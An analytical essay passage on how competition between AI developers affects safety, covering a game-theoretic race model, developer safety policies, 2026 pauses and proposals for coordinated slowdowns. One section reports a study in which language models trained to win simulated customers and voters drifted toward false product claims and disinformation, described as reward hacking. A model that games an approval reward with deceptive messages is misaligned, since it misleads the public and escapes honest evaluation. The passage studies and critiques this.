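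Liability and reputation can change the choice by making accidents more expensive. In the example, the long aisle becomes the better choice once collisions cost the warehouse more than 5. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Liability also requires victims to show who caused the harm.

A law or an enforceable agreement would address the third premise. A fine of 3 for using the shortcut would raise its cost to 6 and make the long aisle better for both warehouses. For this to work, inspectors would have to detect violations, and the law or agreement would have to cover every serious rival, including those abroad.

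### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, later published in the journal *AI and Society* (2016). In the model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

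Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The two effects balance at

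s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if this number is above 1.

Two teams with µ = 1, e = 1 and capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 will both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows its own capability or the other's. The more capable team wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1), which here is half its capability. The stronger team chooses 0.4 and the weaker 0.25. The stronger team wins again, but the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

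If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level to its lead divided by e, which is 0.3 here, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Its score is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which the weaker team could match only by dropping all precautions. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.4 instead, the weaker team could win with one just below 0.1.

The stronger team would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, so cutting precautions only raises the risk. Before the teams know their capabilities, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both choose complete safety, but only 0.25 in the equilibrium. Complete safety isn't stable, because the weaker team could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7.

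The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive. A larger µ means skill matters more and cutting precautions matters less.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
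| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

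Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of everyone's capability is always at least as safe as the alternatives, a result they call surprising. The result is hard to apply because companies publish test results and release products that rivals can examine. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can damage trust, which makes agreement harder to reach. A treaty on training would need inspectors who know roughly what each developer can do.

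The model has one prize and one winner, each developer chooses its level of safety only once, and a disaster harms everybody equally. Later work on longer races qualifies its conclusions. In a 2020 model by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, careless developers move faster but may lose everything in an accident of their own. If such accidents are likely enough, each developer does better by being careful, even without regulation. Speed is better for everyone when accidents are rare enough. A developer's interests conflict with the common interest only between these two levels of risk, so a rule that always punishes speed could do harm.

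### When winning customers is the reward

In the race model, a team knowingly chooses to be less safe. Competition can also make a system less honest without anyone choosing it, if the system is rewarded for success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each setting, they used about 1,000 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and as many for testing. The model wrote competing messages about the same item, such as two sales pitches for a watch case. Another language model played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second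 version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The table shows the results with text feedback. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harm.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Type of harm | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | False product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
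| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | False product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the election messages also rose, from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from a low level in both models.

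The gains also held with human participants in the one setting where El and Zou tested this. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

The harms are less consistent than they appear from the paper's headline figures. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and its election figures combine results from different models. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. When El and Zou gave the simulated people demographic profiles instead of biographies, false product claims and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. In many cases, harmful messages were also a small share of the total, so a large relative increase may mean only a few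 more per thousand.

Here the models compete for the audience's choice, which serves as their reward. That choice is a proxy for a good message, and a false claim can win if the audience can't check it. This is reward hacking of the kind that Liang and colleagues found when people rated a chatbot before learning how its advice turned out. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having rivals, because a company with no competitors could also train a model to maximize sales. But competition gives companies a strong reason to choose such a reward, and El and Zou point out that the harm from the resulting deception usually falls on the public. They also suggest that real users might catch some false claims by drawing on outside knowledge.

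### What developers have done

Developers' safety policies indicate that they take the third premise seriously. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

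The argument for such clauses is that releasing a dangerous system may add little risk if a rival has already released a similar one. But if every developer has such a clause, the first to weaken its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow.

Law can limit how competition affects safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and European Union rules, has no clause about rivals. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. OpenAI still defines the risk levels and judges whether a model meets them, so the framework restricts its procedures more than its decisions. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI is revising that framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds defined there.

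OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes accept a considerable disadvantage for the sake of safety even when its rivals don't. Both pauses followed serious incidents, though, so they don't show that a developer would do this before something goes wrong.

Anthropic's delay is a better test of whether slowing down hurts a developer. In November the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors apparently didn't regard the delay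 as a serious loss.

These decisions count against the version of the argument in which competition rules out every precaution that puts a developer at a disadvantage. They fit the race model better, since a team with a lead can take some precautions without falling behind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race, and a developer in third place might not have made the same decisions.

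### Proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers state the third premise almost exactly, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence of how people inside the companies see their situation, though not of how a company would behave if those tools existed.

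Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

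Anthropic has introduced its own waiting period of 14 days, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. That is less than a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require of every developer. This difference is what we would expect from the race argument, since a developer can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. Sacks argues that only large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance. For example, testing that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company earning $10 billion, and all of it at a company earning $20 million.

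The objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the race argument. A law can protect large companies and still reduce the danger, and in the race model fewer teams usually means lower risk. Exempting small models would answer much of the objection, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the leading company decide how the industry should slow down.

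In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture or an election tactic. This is a poor test of sincerity, because a developer that wants everyone to slow down may still be afraid to do so alone.

In a September essay quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei also argued that without China's participation, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In the race model, the leader's safety similarly depends on the size of its lead when capabilities are public. A US law would therefore bind American rivals but would not remove competitive pressure from abroad.

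The main agreement between the companies so far is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

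Such an agreement can still help by making it easier to see which developers take precautions, so that customers, investors and recruits can reward them. But a signer that breaks its promise faces no fixed penalty. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found that the calls for regulation had produced no new laws.
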